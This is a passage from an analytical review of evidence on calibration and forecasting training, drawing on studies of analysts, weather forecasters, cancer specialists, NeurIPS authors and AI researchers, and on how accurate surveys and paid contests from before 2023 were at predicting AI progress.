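The effect size, d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. A value of 1 is large. The true/false error could have grown in size by chance, but the shift towards underconfidence is unlikely to be due to chance.

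Averaging the two kinds of question would hide the problem. The analysts' average overconfidence across both fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but that average combines intervals that were still too narrow with true/false answers that were underconfident. Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both tasks and call it fortunate that they found opposite errors. If they had tested only intervals, they would have concluded that the course worked very well.

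They interpret the results as a general drop in confidence. The analysts became less confident even where their confidence had already been too low, whereas people who had become better at judging how much they knew would have become more confident there. Better self-knowledge should also have helped the same people on both tasks, but an analyst's improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other (correlation −0.06).

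The course's content is a plausible reason for the shift. It includes far more warnings about overconfidence than about underconfidence, an instruction to start with extremely wide intervals, and the premortem. Its feedback tables have grades for slight and extreme overconfidence, but only for slight underconfidence.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence than the shift. With only 20 questions, luck alone typically moves a person's true/false score by about 9 percentage points, so measured improvements are noisy and a real link between them could be hard to see. The lack of a control group is less worrying because Babadimas and colleagues found improvement only in students who received calibration feedback. Those students' 80% intervals contained the true value 42% of the time before feedback and 59% after, while a comparison group that took the same tests without feedback did not improve.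 A harder second test can't explain why the analysts became more underconfident. They answered slightly fewer true/false questions correctly after the course (76%, down from 80%), which would have made them look less underconfident if their confidence had stayed the same.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) says people can train calibration, like physical fitness, through habit, feedback and repetition. The experiments support this in the limited sense that feedback changes how confident people are. The analysts' results give no sign that a few hours of feedback teaches people when to be confident.

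### From quizzes to forecasts

Quiz questions have known answers, so doing well on them may not help with forecasting. The available studies of actual forecasts are modestly encouraging. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Stone and Opel report that the forecasts were about football games. Feedback on calibration improved calibration, but neither it nor feedback on resolution improved resolution.

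*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) tested whether general calibration practice carries over to forecasting. 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The app needed no instructor, so a lab could offer something similar at very little cost.

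The analysis compared students who were similar on measured characteristics, not randomly assigned groups, so unmeasured differences such as effort could explain part of the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Its result conflicts with the analysts' results less than it seems to, because a group that starts out overconfident will improve whether the training gives it better judgment or only lowers its confidence.

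Forecasts from the Good Judgment Project let us roughly separate these effects. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years. It compared the probability that volunteers gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened. Overall, the volunteers were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, but those randomly assigned to both training and teamwork were overconfident by only about 1 point.

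| Group | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8, so most of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence and some from higher accuracy. The extra accuracy may have come from the course's lessons on reasoning rather than its short calibration quiz. Moore and colleagues call the training "astoundingly effective" because one hour of it halved overconfidence over the following year.

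The untrained forecasters were only slightly overconfident, though. If every untrained forecast on a yes-or-no question had been 4.3 points too confident, correcting all of them would have improved the Brier score by only about 0.004 on the 0 to 2 scale. The trained volunteers' advantage in the first season was about ten times as large. The actual errors varied in size, so correcting them would have improved the score more, but lower average confidence is unlikely to explain most of the course's benefit.

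The errors were largest when people claimed to be certain. Volunteers gave 100% in 7.8% of forecasts but were right in only 84% of those. When they said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. Certainty was least justified soon after a question opened. A lab could therefore get part of the benefit of calibration training just by ruling out forecasts of 0% or 100% for models that are still months away.

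Volunteers with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably better calibrated or more accurate either. Even AI researchers who correctly believe they know a subject well may not know how far to trust their forecasts.

### Why weather forecasters do so well

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated professionals. Lichtenstein and colleagues report results that the US Weather Bureau collected nationwide in 1967 and 1968. Forecasters' probabilities of rain or snow differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points for the nearest of the three periods they forecast, and by 5 points for the most distant.

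Weather forecasters were not always this well calibrated. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain or snow across most of the probability range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest they were protecting themselves, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited the later improvement partly to forecasters' years of experience with probabilities. He also thought the newer data looked better because they came from forecasters' everyday work, while some earlier studies had used experiments or unfamiliar kinds of question.

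Weather forecasters work in conditions that help people learn. They answer nearly the same question every day, state a number, and soon find out what happened. They also have long records of how often it rains in similar conditions. Kelly and Mandel note that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who also get prompt feedback, are well calibrated too.

AI researchers share some of these conditions. Benchmark scores are numerical and available soon after a model is tested. But a lab may release only a few major models a year, and each may differ from the last in size, training method and which benchmarks matter. A researcher could need years to collect as many resolved forecasts as a weather forecaster gets in a few months. Forecasting smaller questions, such as the result of a planned training experiment, could provide more practice. The early transfer experiments give some reason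 to hope that this practice would improve forecasts of major models, because the tasks are similar, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Measured calibration also depends on the exact wording of a forecast. In a study of rain forecasts in Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace of rain, meaning less than a hundredth of an inch. For six-hour forecasts, their probabilities were well calibrated if traces counted and too high if they did not. Similarly, if a benchmark forecast does not specify how many attempts the model gets or which tools it may use, the researcher could be judged overconfident because of a disagreement about the rules.

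Practice on trivia also won't remove a researcher's incentive to overstate the chance of a new capability. Researchers could have this incentive if managers criticise them more for missing a capability than for raising a false alarm.

### When less confidence helps

A general loss of confidence can help or hurt a person's forecasts, depending on how overconfident she was. Suppose a researcher learns to lower every 90% forecast to 80%. If those events happen 70% of the time, the squared gap between her forecasts and the observed frequency falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so her Brier score (on the 0 to 1 scale) improves by 0.03. If they happen 85% of the time, she goes from 5 points too high to 5 points too low, and her score stays the same. If they happen 95% of the time, the squared gap grows from 0.0025 to 0.0225, and her score worsens by 0.02. Lowering confidence helps only when the reduction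 is less than twice the original overconfidence.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so the same person can need to lower their confidence on some questions and raise it on others. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 general-knowledge questions to 12 untrained people, 15 people trained in calibration three months to a year earlier, and eight calibration researchers and assistants, including themselves. On average, the untrained people were overconfident by 5.7 points, while the trained people were underconfident by 2.9 points and the experts by 6.8. The experts had read so much about overconfidence that they overcorrected, and they were no better calibrated than the untrained people.

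The trained people had the lowest calibration error, so some benefit of practice appears to last for months. But they were no better than untrained people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. When their accuracy rose by 10 points between the hard and easy questions, their average confidence should also have risen by 10, but it rose by only about 3, compared with about 4 for untrained people and 6 for experts. The training had changed the difficulty at which people were well calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimate that untrained people would be best calibrated on a test where they got about 78% of the answers right, and trained people on one where they got about 63% right. They warn that the trained group may have been lucky to receive a test that suited them.

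Questions about AI also vary in difficulty. It is usually easy to predict whether the next model will beat the current one on a standard coding test, and a researcher who has learned to doubt everything might say 80% when 97% would be right. It is much harder to predict how well the model will do on a kind of task that no earlier model could attempt, and there the same doubt would probably improve the forecast. To find out which correction its staff need, a lab would have to check their past forecasts separately for easy and hard questions, and for probabilities and intervals.

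Lowering a researcher's confidence can make a lab more or less cautious. Suppose she is 90% sure that the next model will lack a capability that requires extra security. If training lowers her confidence to 75%, her estimate of the chance that the lab will need the security rises from 10% to 25%, and the lab may start preparing sooner. But if she is 90% sure that the model will have the capability, the same loss of confidence lowers her estimate from 90% to 75%, and the lab may decide it can wait.

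## Has training helped technical experts forecast in their own fields?

Few participants in the training experiments described so far were forecasting in their own fields. Technical experts may be harder to train, because they already have opinions about the subject and often a stake in the outcome.

The closest test of whether the benefits of training carry over to technical experts is a randomised trial with cancer specialists, which found no benefit. But the trial tested only a short round of feedback, and the specialists were already well calibrated. AI researchers seem much worse calibrated, at least about their own papers, so training has more to correct.

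### A feedback trial with cancer specialists

Doussau and colleagues recruited 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma in 2017 and randomly assigned some of them to get feedback on practice forecasts of five completed trials. All of them then forecast whether ongoing trials would achieve their main goal, making 1,217 forecasts on 25 trials in total. The practice questions were the same kind as the real ones, so this was an easier test of transfer than training people on trivia and then having them forecast.

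| | Feedback | No feedback | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Both groups scored better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50% (lower is better). The small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, but the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. The Good Judgment Project's course appeared to improve scores by 6 to 12%. If feedback had helped as much, the score would have fallen from 0.22 to between 0.19 and 0.21. The feedback group's 95% confidence interval, 0.20 to 0.23, includes much of that range.

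The most likely reason calibration did not improve is that it was already good. The untrained group's calibration error was only 0.01, so perfect recalibration would have lowered its Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21.

Five results are also too few to learn much from. Suppose a specialist correctly gives each of five trials a 60% chance of success. About a third of the time, two or fewer will succeed, and she may wrongly conclude that she is too optimistic. People in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment got most of their improvement from the first round of feedback, but that round covered 200 questions.

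Neither explanation accounts for the lack of a clear gain in discrimination, where the specialists had plenty of room to improve. The content of the training may be the reason, since learning that a forecast was wrong does not show a specialist what she should have looked at instead. Stone and Opel's art students likewise needed a lecture rather than calibration feedback to tell the periods apart.

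Other recent experiments give some support to the idea that instruction matters more than feedback. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), one group received a score after every answer and a report on its over- or underconfidence after every block of questions, but its calibration did not improve. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports that about 30 minutes of instruction made people noticeably more accurate (d = 0.56, which gives a trained person about a 65% chance of beating an untrained one). The untrained group read popular articles about forecasting that contained no advice on accuracy. The Good Judgment Project's experiment had no such comparison group, so the 2024 result is better evidence that a course's content matters.

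Instruction can also change how people explain their forecasts without clearly making the forecasts more accurate. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 new Good Judgment Project volunteers who had taken the probability course with 199 who had not. Those who had taken the course used its techniques more often in their written explanations. Their advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant, even with three seasons of newcomers combined. A lab that judged a course by whether its researchers had started to mention base rates could therefore wrongly conclude that their forecasts had improved.

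### How well specialists forecast without training

Other medical studies show which errors a course for experts would have to correct, and these errors differ between groups. Benjamin and colleagues surveyed leaders of clinical trials, who were too optimistic about everything they were asked. They expected to finish on time far more often than they did. On average, they gave a 79% chance of recruiting as many patients as planned, and more than half put the chance at 90% or higher, but only 43% of the trials met their target. Their Brier score for recruitment was 0.38, worse than the 0.26 for a forecast based on how often other trials had recruited enough patients. They were less overoptimistic about whether the treatment would work (60% on average, against 43% that did), though only 104 of the 740 leaders who replied had results by the time of the analysis.

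Specialists who forecast other people's trials had a different weakness, in that they could not tell which trials would succeed. Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 oncologists about five ongoing trials in their own specialties (*Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*). On average, the oncologists gave a 34% chance of success, close to the 40% of trials that succeeded. But their discrimination was only 0.52, and their Brier score of 0.29 was worse than they would have got by always saying 50%. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but did not improve discrimination.

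An algorithm that used base rates scored 0.19 on the same trials. If 40% of trials succeed, giving every trial the same forecast can't score better than 0.24, so the algorithm must have used different rates for different kinds of trial. The oncologists could also have looked up the success rate for each kind of trial, which is the sort of thing people learn from a lesson on reference classes but not from feedback on five trials.

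One group of cancer specialists could not discriminate at all, while those in the feedback trial did fairly well, most likely because the two groups were forecasting different clinical trials. A study can collect a thousand forecasts and still cover only 15 or 25 events, so a few surprising results can make a whole profession look very good or very bad at forecasting.

There is even less evidence in neurology. *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020) asked 71 experts to forecast the results of three trials, in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The study used a version of the Brier score that gives partial credit for near misses, so its scores can't be compared with the others here. The experts' average forecast was much worse than a noncommittal one for the stroke trial (0.340 against 0.185) and about as good for the other two. Only 18% of the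 experts beat the noncommittal forecast. Their 95% ranges contained the true result only 44% of the time, a kind of overconfidence that calibration practice usually reduces. Experts working on the trials did about as well as those who were not.

Experts' forecasts can look much better when they are graded more loosely. In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) revisited a panel's 2001 predictions about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. A new panel judged 15 of the 17 predictions to be close to correct or at least in the right direction. An overconfident forecaster can easily be right about direction. The original panel also failed to predict three breakthroughs.

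### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Researchers have been better at predicting which published psychology findings will hold up when another team repeats the experiment. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), participants forecast the results of 28 repeats of well-known studies. They first stated probabilities in a survey and then traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell bets and the price serves as a pooled forecast. The survey implied that 65% of the findings would replicate and the market implied 70%, compared with the 57% that did.

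The market prices were moderately correlated with the results (0.43), and the average survey answers were less so (0.26, with a margin of error that includes zero). In earlier studies of the same kind, which Gordon and colleagues had pooled, the correlations were stronger, at 0.58 for markets and 0.56 for surveys. Forecasters in those studies, too, overestimated the share of findings that would replicate, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

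Nobody had trained these forecasters, so their advantage over the oncologists probably comes from the task. They could read the original paper and the plan for repeating it, and they knew the new study would be large enough to detect the original effect. Weak evidence in the original paper could be a sign that the finding wouldn't replicate. They could also draw on several large replication projects, in which roughly 30 to 50% of findings in social psychology had held up. An oncologist reading about a new drug has much less to go on, because the result depends on biology that nobody understands yet.

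This success does not extend to every field. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports cancer researchers' forecasts of whether five laboratory studies would replicate. None did. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, only 20% correctly gave the repeat study less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The average Brier score was 0.55, which a forecaster would get by giving every study a 74% chance of replicating. With only five studies, the researchers may have been unlucky, but they seem not to have considered how often such findings fail to replicate.

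### AI researchers and their own papers

The largest study of AI researchers' probability forecasts was about peer review. For *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed authors shortly after the 2021 submission deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked for the probability that each of the author's papers would be accepted, and received 9,907 answers covering 6,278 papers. The question included the base rate, an acceptance rate of about 21% over the previous four years.

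The median answer was a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers. About half the answers were 75% or higher, and more than 5% were 100%. Answers up to 35% were quite well calibrated. Above that, the chance of acceptance did not rise with the answer, so a paper whose author said 90% was no more likely to be accepted than one whose author said 50%.

Authors with more reviewing experience were somewhat better at forecasting whether their own papers would be accepted. Those whom the conference had invited to oversee reviews had a Brier score of 0.33 (on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better), and those invited to review had 0.36. The remaining authors did worse. But even the two invited groups would have done better by always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. They had seen many other people's papers rejected, but apparently didn't take this into account when forecasting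 their own.

Chance plays a large part in peer review, which limits how accurately anyone could predict decisions. In a separate experiment at the same conference, two committees reviewed the same papers independently and disagreed on 23% of them. *PaperScorer* (2026) uses this figure to estimate that someone who knew every paper's true chance of acceptance would predict about 83% of decisions correctly, compared with 74% for someone who always predicted rejection.

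The disagreement rate also gives the best possible Brier score. If a paper's true chance of acceptance is p, the two committees disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A forecaster who knows p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is half the disagreement rate. Half of 0.23 is 0.115. A forecaster who gave every paper the base rate would score about 0.19. The invited reviewers did much worse than both, at 0.36, and chance accounts for only about a third of that score.

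Most of the rest is miscalibration. The authors' average forecast was 68%, but only 27% of the answers concerned papers that were accepted. Their calibration error was therefore at least the square of that gap, about 0.17, which is more than ten times the error that Doussau and colleagues found in their cancer specialists. Calibration training that failed with the specialists could therefore still help AI researchers a great deal.

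The authors' numbers may not be fully reliable. Authors answered for only 27% of the author–paper pairs, and some may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, although the organisers promised confidentiality. Acceptance is also a decision made by other people, so predicting it is quite different from predicting a benchmark score. Still, the authors' optimism resembles that of the clinical trial leaders, who were also forecasting their own work.

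| Forecast | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Own work** | | |
| Trial leaders: treatment works | 60% | 43% |
| Trial leaders: enough patients recruited | 79% | 43% |
| Trial leaders: data collection ends on time | 72% | 13% |
| NeurIPS authors: paper accepted | 68% | 27% |
| **Other people's work** | | |
| Oncologists: treatment works | 34% | 40% |
| Psychology survey: finding replicates | 65% | 57% |

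The table suggests that a lab should check its researchers' forecasts of their own projects separately from their forecasts of everyone else's, because forecasts of their own projects are more likely to need correcting. The questions differ too much for this to be proof that working on a project makes researchers more optimistic about it, and the cancer researchers who expected other people's findings to replicate are a clear exception.

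Giving people the base rate is evidently not enough to correct their forecasts, since the NeurIPS authors had it in front of them when they answered. Presumably most of them thought their paper was better than the typical submission and adjusted much too far from the base rate. A useful course would have to teach people how far to move from a base rate, as well as where to find one.

### Predicting which AI idea will work

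Forecasting the result of an AI experiment is closer to forecasting capabilities. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether researchers could tell which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. In one pair, for example, both ideas were methods for getting a language model to ignore its safety rules, and the question was which would succeed more often. The pairs came from published papers, so the answers were known, but the descriptions left out the results.

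The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, who had published an average of 18.6 papers each. Five researchers who knew the topic, such as reasoning or AI agents, judged each pair, spending about nine minutes per judgment. The majority choice was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing.

With so few pairs, the experts could have some skill that the test missed. If they were typically right 60% of the time, a result this bad would not be very surprising. Wen and colleagues also give a more favourable figure, 60% for the best expert in each topic, but it doesn't show any skill either because they picked the best expert after seeing the results. If five people each tossed a coin for nine pairs, the luckiest would be right about 69% of the time on average.

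The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Each expert's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, but the majority includes the expert's own vote, so five people answering by coin toss would each match it 69% of the time. The experts were mostly not following a shared theory of what works, good or bad. However, they were often misled by ideas that were mathematically complex but ineffective, and training could warn people about that.

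The answers were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Before this training it did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports the same 77% accuracy on another set of pairs for a much smaller model trained on about 10,000 examples. Past results therefore contain patterns that help to predict new ones. It is unclear whether people could learn these patterns, since no researcher will work through thousands of practice questions, but five would certainly not be enough.

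Results of individual experiments are partly predictable too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models the description of a machine-learning experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same project, and asked them to predict the next score. On 1,173 experiments, the best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. The study did not test people on this task, but it did compare people and models at choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to get equally good results. A lab might get better forecasts of its experiments by asking a model than by training its staff.

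### Knowing what can be predicted

Experts may be able to tell which of their predictions are likely to be right, even when most are wrong. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation. The scientists were right about 20% of the time. They also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable.

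When the NeurIPS authors gave answers above 35%, they lacked this ability to judge how predictable a question is. It may be easier to judge this for a stranger's experiment than for one's own paper. Labs therefore have a reason to ask researchers how predictable a capability question is before asking for a probability, since researchers may judge this well without any training.

However, experts in a field are not always the best at forecasting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of a randomised trial that measured how much access to large language models helps people with laboratory biology. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. This is one of the few such comparisons on a question about what AI can do. It shows that some forecasting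 skill carries over to a technical subject, but not that a virologist could acquire that skill from a course.

The oncologists and the language researchers had expertise but showed almost no resolution. This also complicates the common view, described as plausible in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, that training improves calibration while expertise improves resolution. Expertise probably helps only where the field already understands what separates success from failure.

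### When training might carry over to AI

No trial of forecasting training for engineers, scientists or AI researchers appears to have been published since 2024, although companies may have run some privately. The closest recent work is in medical education. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* randomly assigned South Korean medical students to one of two 15-minute videos on working out what a screening test result means. A month later, it tested whether they could apply the training to similar problems outside medicine. Unlike forecasts of next year's AI, those problems have answers that students can calculate.

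The usual success story among technical experts comes from the oil company Shell, which began giving its geologists calibration feedback decades ago. They are reportedly well calibrated now about which sites will produce oil, though this evidence does not come from a trial. If the reports are right, the geologists had much the same advantages as weather forecasters, since drilling showed whether each site had oil.

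Small training experiments could give AI researchers similar practice. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human experts in their study first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. People who work this way already have a sense of how uncertain a result is, and practice might help them express it as well-calibrated probabilities.

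Training also looks promising for forecasts of a team's own projects, such as whether a new method will beat the current one or whether a model will be ready by June. If researchers are as optimistic about these as they are about their papers, correcting for that optimism could improve their scores by far more than the 6 to 12% in the geopolitical tournament. They would need to know little more than how often earlier projects succeeded. The main obstacle is that people tend to see their own project as an exception.

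Training is much less promising for helping experts choose between two untested ideas. If they are close to guessing, calibration training would make them less confident, but the lab would still not know which idea to fund.

Forecasts of a new model's capabilities fall between these cases. Researchers can reason from trends in earlier models, as the psychologists could from the original papers. When they forecast an ability that no earlier model has shown, they are more like an oncologist with a new drug. They may also err in a different direction. A researcher can overrate her own paper and still underestimate what the next model will do. In that case, a course that taught her to be less optimistic about everything would make her capability forecasts worse.

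## How accurate were forecasts of AI progress made before 2023?

In the best-documented forecasts made before 2023, AI researchers and general forecasters alike expected language models to improve at mathematics and exams much more slowly than they did. But robots and game-playing systems mostly arrived later than researchers had expected, and progress on one of the four benchmarks in a 2021 forecasting contest was also slower than predicted.

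In a tournament that compared superforecasters with domain experts, the experts assigned higher probabilities to the AI progress that later occurred. But this result is based on few experts and even fewer separate events.

### The 2016 survey looked accurate

The longest record of these forecasts starts with a survey of AI researchers in May and June 2016, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. Each researcher saw only a few milestones, so some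 milestones received as few as 24 forecasts.

Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts six and a half years later. The researchers' median answers implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would have happened by then, and Levermore judged that ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, where always saying 50% scores 0.25. Their score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long.

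The researchers were therefore about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but much less accurate about which ones. By Levermore's judgments, AI reached four of the eight milestones the researchers had given at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. A forecast of 31% for every milestone would also have scored 0.21. Nobody in 2016 knew that 31% was the right figure, so the researchers deserve credit for coming close to it, but their score reflects good calibration with little resolution.

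Levermore reads the results a little more favourably. Randomly reassigning the forecasts among the milestones gave a score of 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which areas would move fastest. But that figure comes from a single reassignment, and the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27 by the same method. Levermore also rounded the forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and estimates that such shortcuts made the score 5 to 10% worse. Either way, the forecasts showed only limited resolution.

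The grades also depend on who is judging. Levermore's own 90% interval for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. The writer Scott Alexander graded the same survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. He was especially impressed by their forecast of 2023 for the history essay, which he considers exactly right, but in February 2023 Levermore had marked the essay as not yet achieved. The 2023 forecast was also the median answer to only one version of the question. When Grace and colleagues combined both versions, the forecast was 2026, which would be three years too late by Alexander's grading.

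### Signs that the answers were guesses

Half the researchers gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. The two versions of the question should have produced the same forecast, but for a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the first group's median answer was a 50% chance within ten years and the second group's was 27.5%.

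The wording mattered even more for human-level AI. The researchers' combined forecast was that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people in 45 years, but that they would take 122 years to do the same for every *occupation*. For one version of the question, which asked for the chance of this happening within 20 years, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports medians of 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations. An AI lab that asked about a dangerous capability in only one way might never notice that another wording would have produced a very different answer.

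Round numbers are another sign of guessing. In Levermore's table, the median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 milestones, including assembling any Lego set, writing simple Python programs and imitating a Taylor Swift song. Researchers who could tell which of these tasks were harder for AI would probably have given more varied answers, though ten years may have been a reasonable guess for each one.

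The largest errors were in mathematics, but they became clear only after the 2023 grades. The median answers gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest, by 2051, and only a 10% chance by 2031. For proving new theorems worthy of the top journals, the 50% date was 2066. Both 50% dates were decades too late. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and have since proved research-level theorems.

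### The 2022 survey missed what had already happened

The survey's organisers ran it again between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions, and 738 researchers replied, or 17% of those contacted (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed.

This time, by Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the researchers had forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Some had happened before the survey began. The researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had already beaten top professionals at poker in 2019. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, but Alexander dates that achievement to 2021.

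The researchers may have misread the questions about milestones AI had already reached, because they assumed nobody would ask about those. That can't explain their errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT met, which AI had not yet reached when they answered. The right answer for those five was three months, but the researchers' answers ranged from four to ten years.

Alexander suggests that the researchers in both surveys gave stock answers based on how hard each task seemed, rather than really forecasting dates. The stock answer might be three years for something easy, five to ten for something harder and about 50 for something very hard. On this theory, people would give the same answers in any year. The stock answer for medium-hard tasks happened to be about right in 2016 but was far too long by 2022.

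If the theory were completely right, every forecast date would have become six years later between the surveys. If the researchers had been forecasting fixed dates and had learned nothing new, the dates would not have changed. The median change was three years. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because researchers could also have chosen later dates for good reasons, such as slow progress in robotics.

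In 2022 the researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam students by 2027 and to prove publishable theorems by 2037. Earlier forecasts had been 2051 and 2066. Both changes were large and in the right direction. But the order in which the researchers expected AI to reach milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

Their forecast for human-level AI hardly changed between the first two surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060. A year later it had moved to 2047, based on answers from 1,714 of the 2,778 researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). That survey took place in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace, Stewart and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. In all three surveys, most respondents answered a short questionnaire once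 and had nothing to gain from being right.

### Paid forecasters and four benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had built one of the leading mathematics benchmarks, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

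| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

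The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check how likely they had considered the actual results. The results for video recognition and the altered images were both within the range they thought likely, though towards its edge. They had treated the MATH and MMLU results as nearly impossible. On MATH, AI systems reached in one year the score the forecasters had expected for 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that 2025 forecast surprisingly high when he first saw it.

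Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, the altered-image benchmark, which measures robustness, or how well a system copes when someone tries to make it fail. Overestimating progress here is as serious for a lab as the other errors, because a forecaster who expects defences to improve faster than they do will be too relaxed about safety.

The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and the contest would have had one big surprise instead of two. The forecasters would still have been wrong about how close a breakthrough was, but their scores would not have shown it until the following year.

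Hypermind's software may also have made the forecasters look worse than they were, because it limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions. That limit doesn't explain the MATH result. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, another group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores using software without the limit, and they gave only about a one in four chance that scores would be above 50.3% by 2026.

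*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises Steinhardt's project as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress. The evidence about AI experts is weak for the first year. Steinhardt believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but those researchers had not written down probabilities, and he relied on conversations, his own expectations and a remark that MATH was pointless because no model would make progress on it.

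### One hour with a research group

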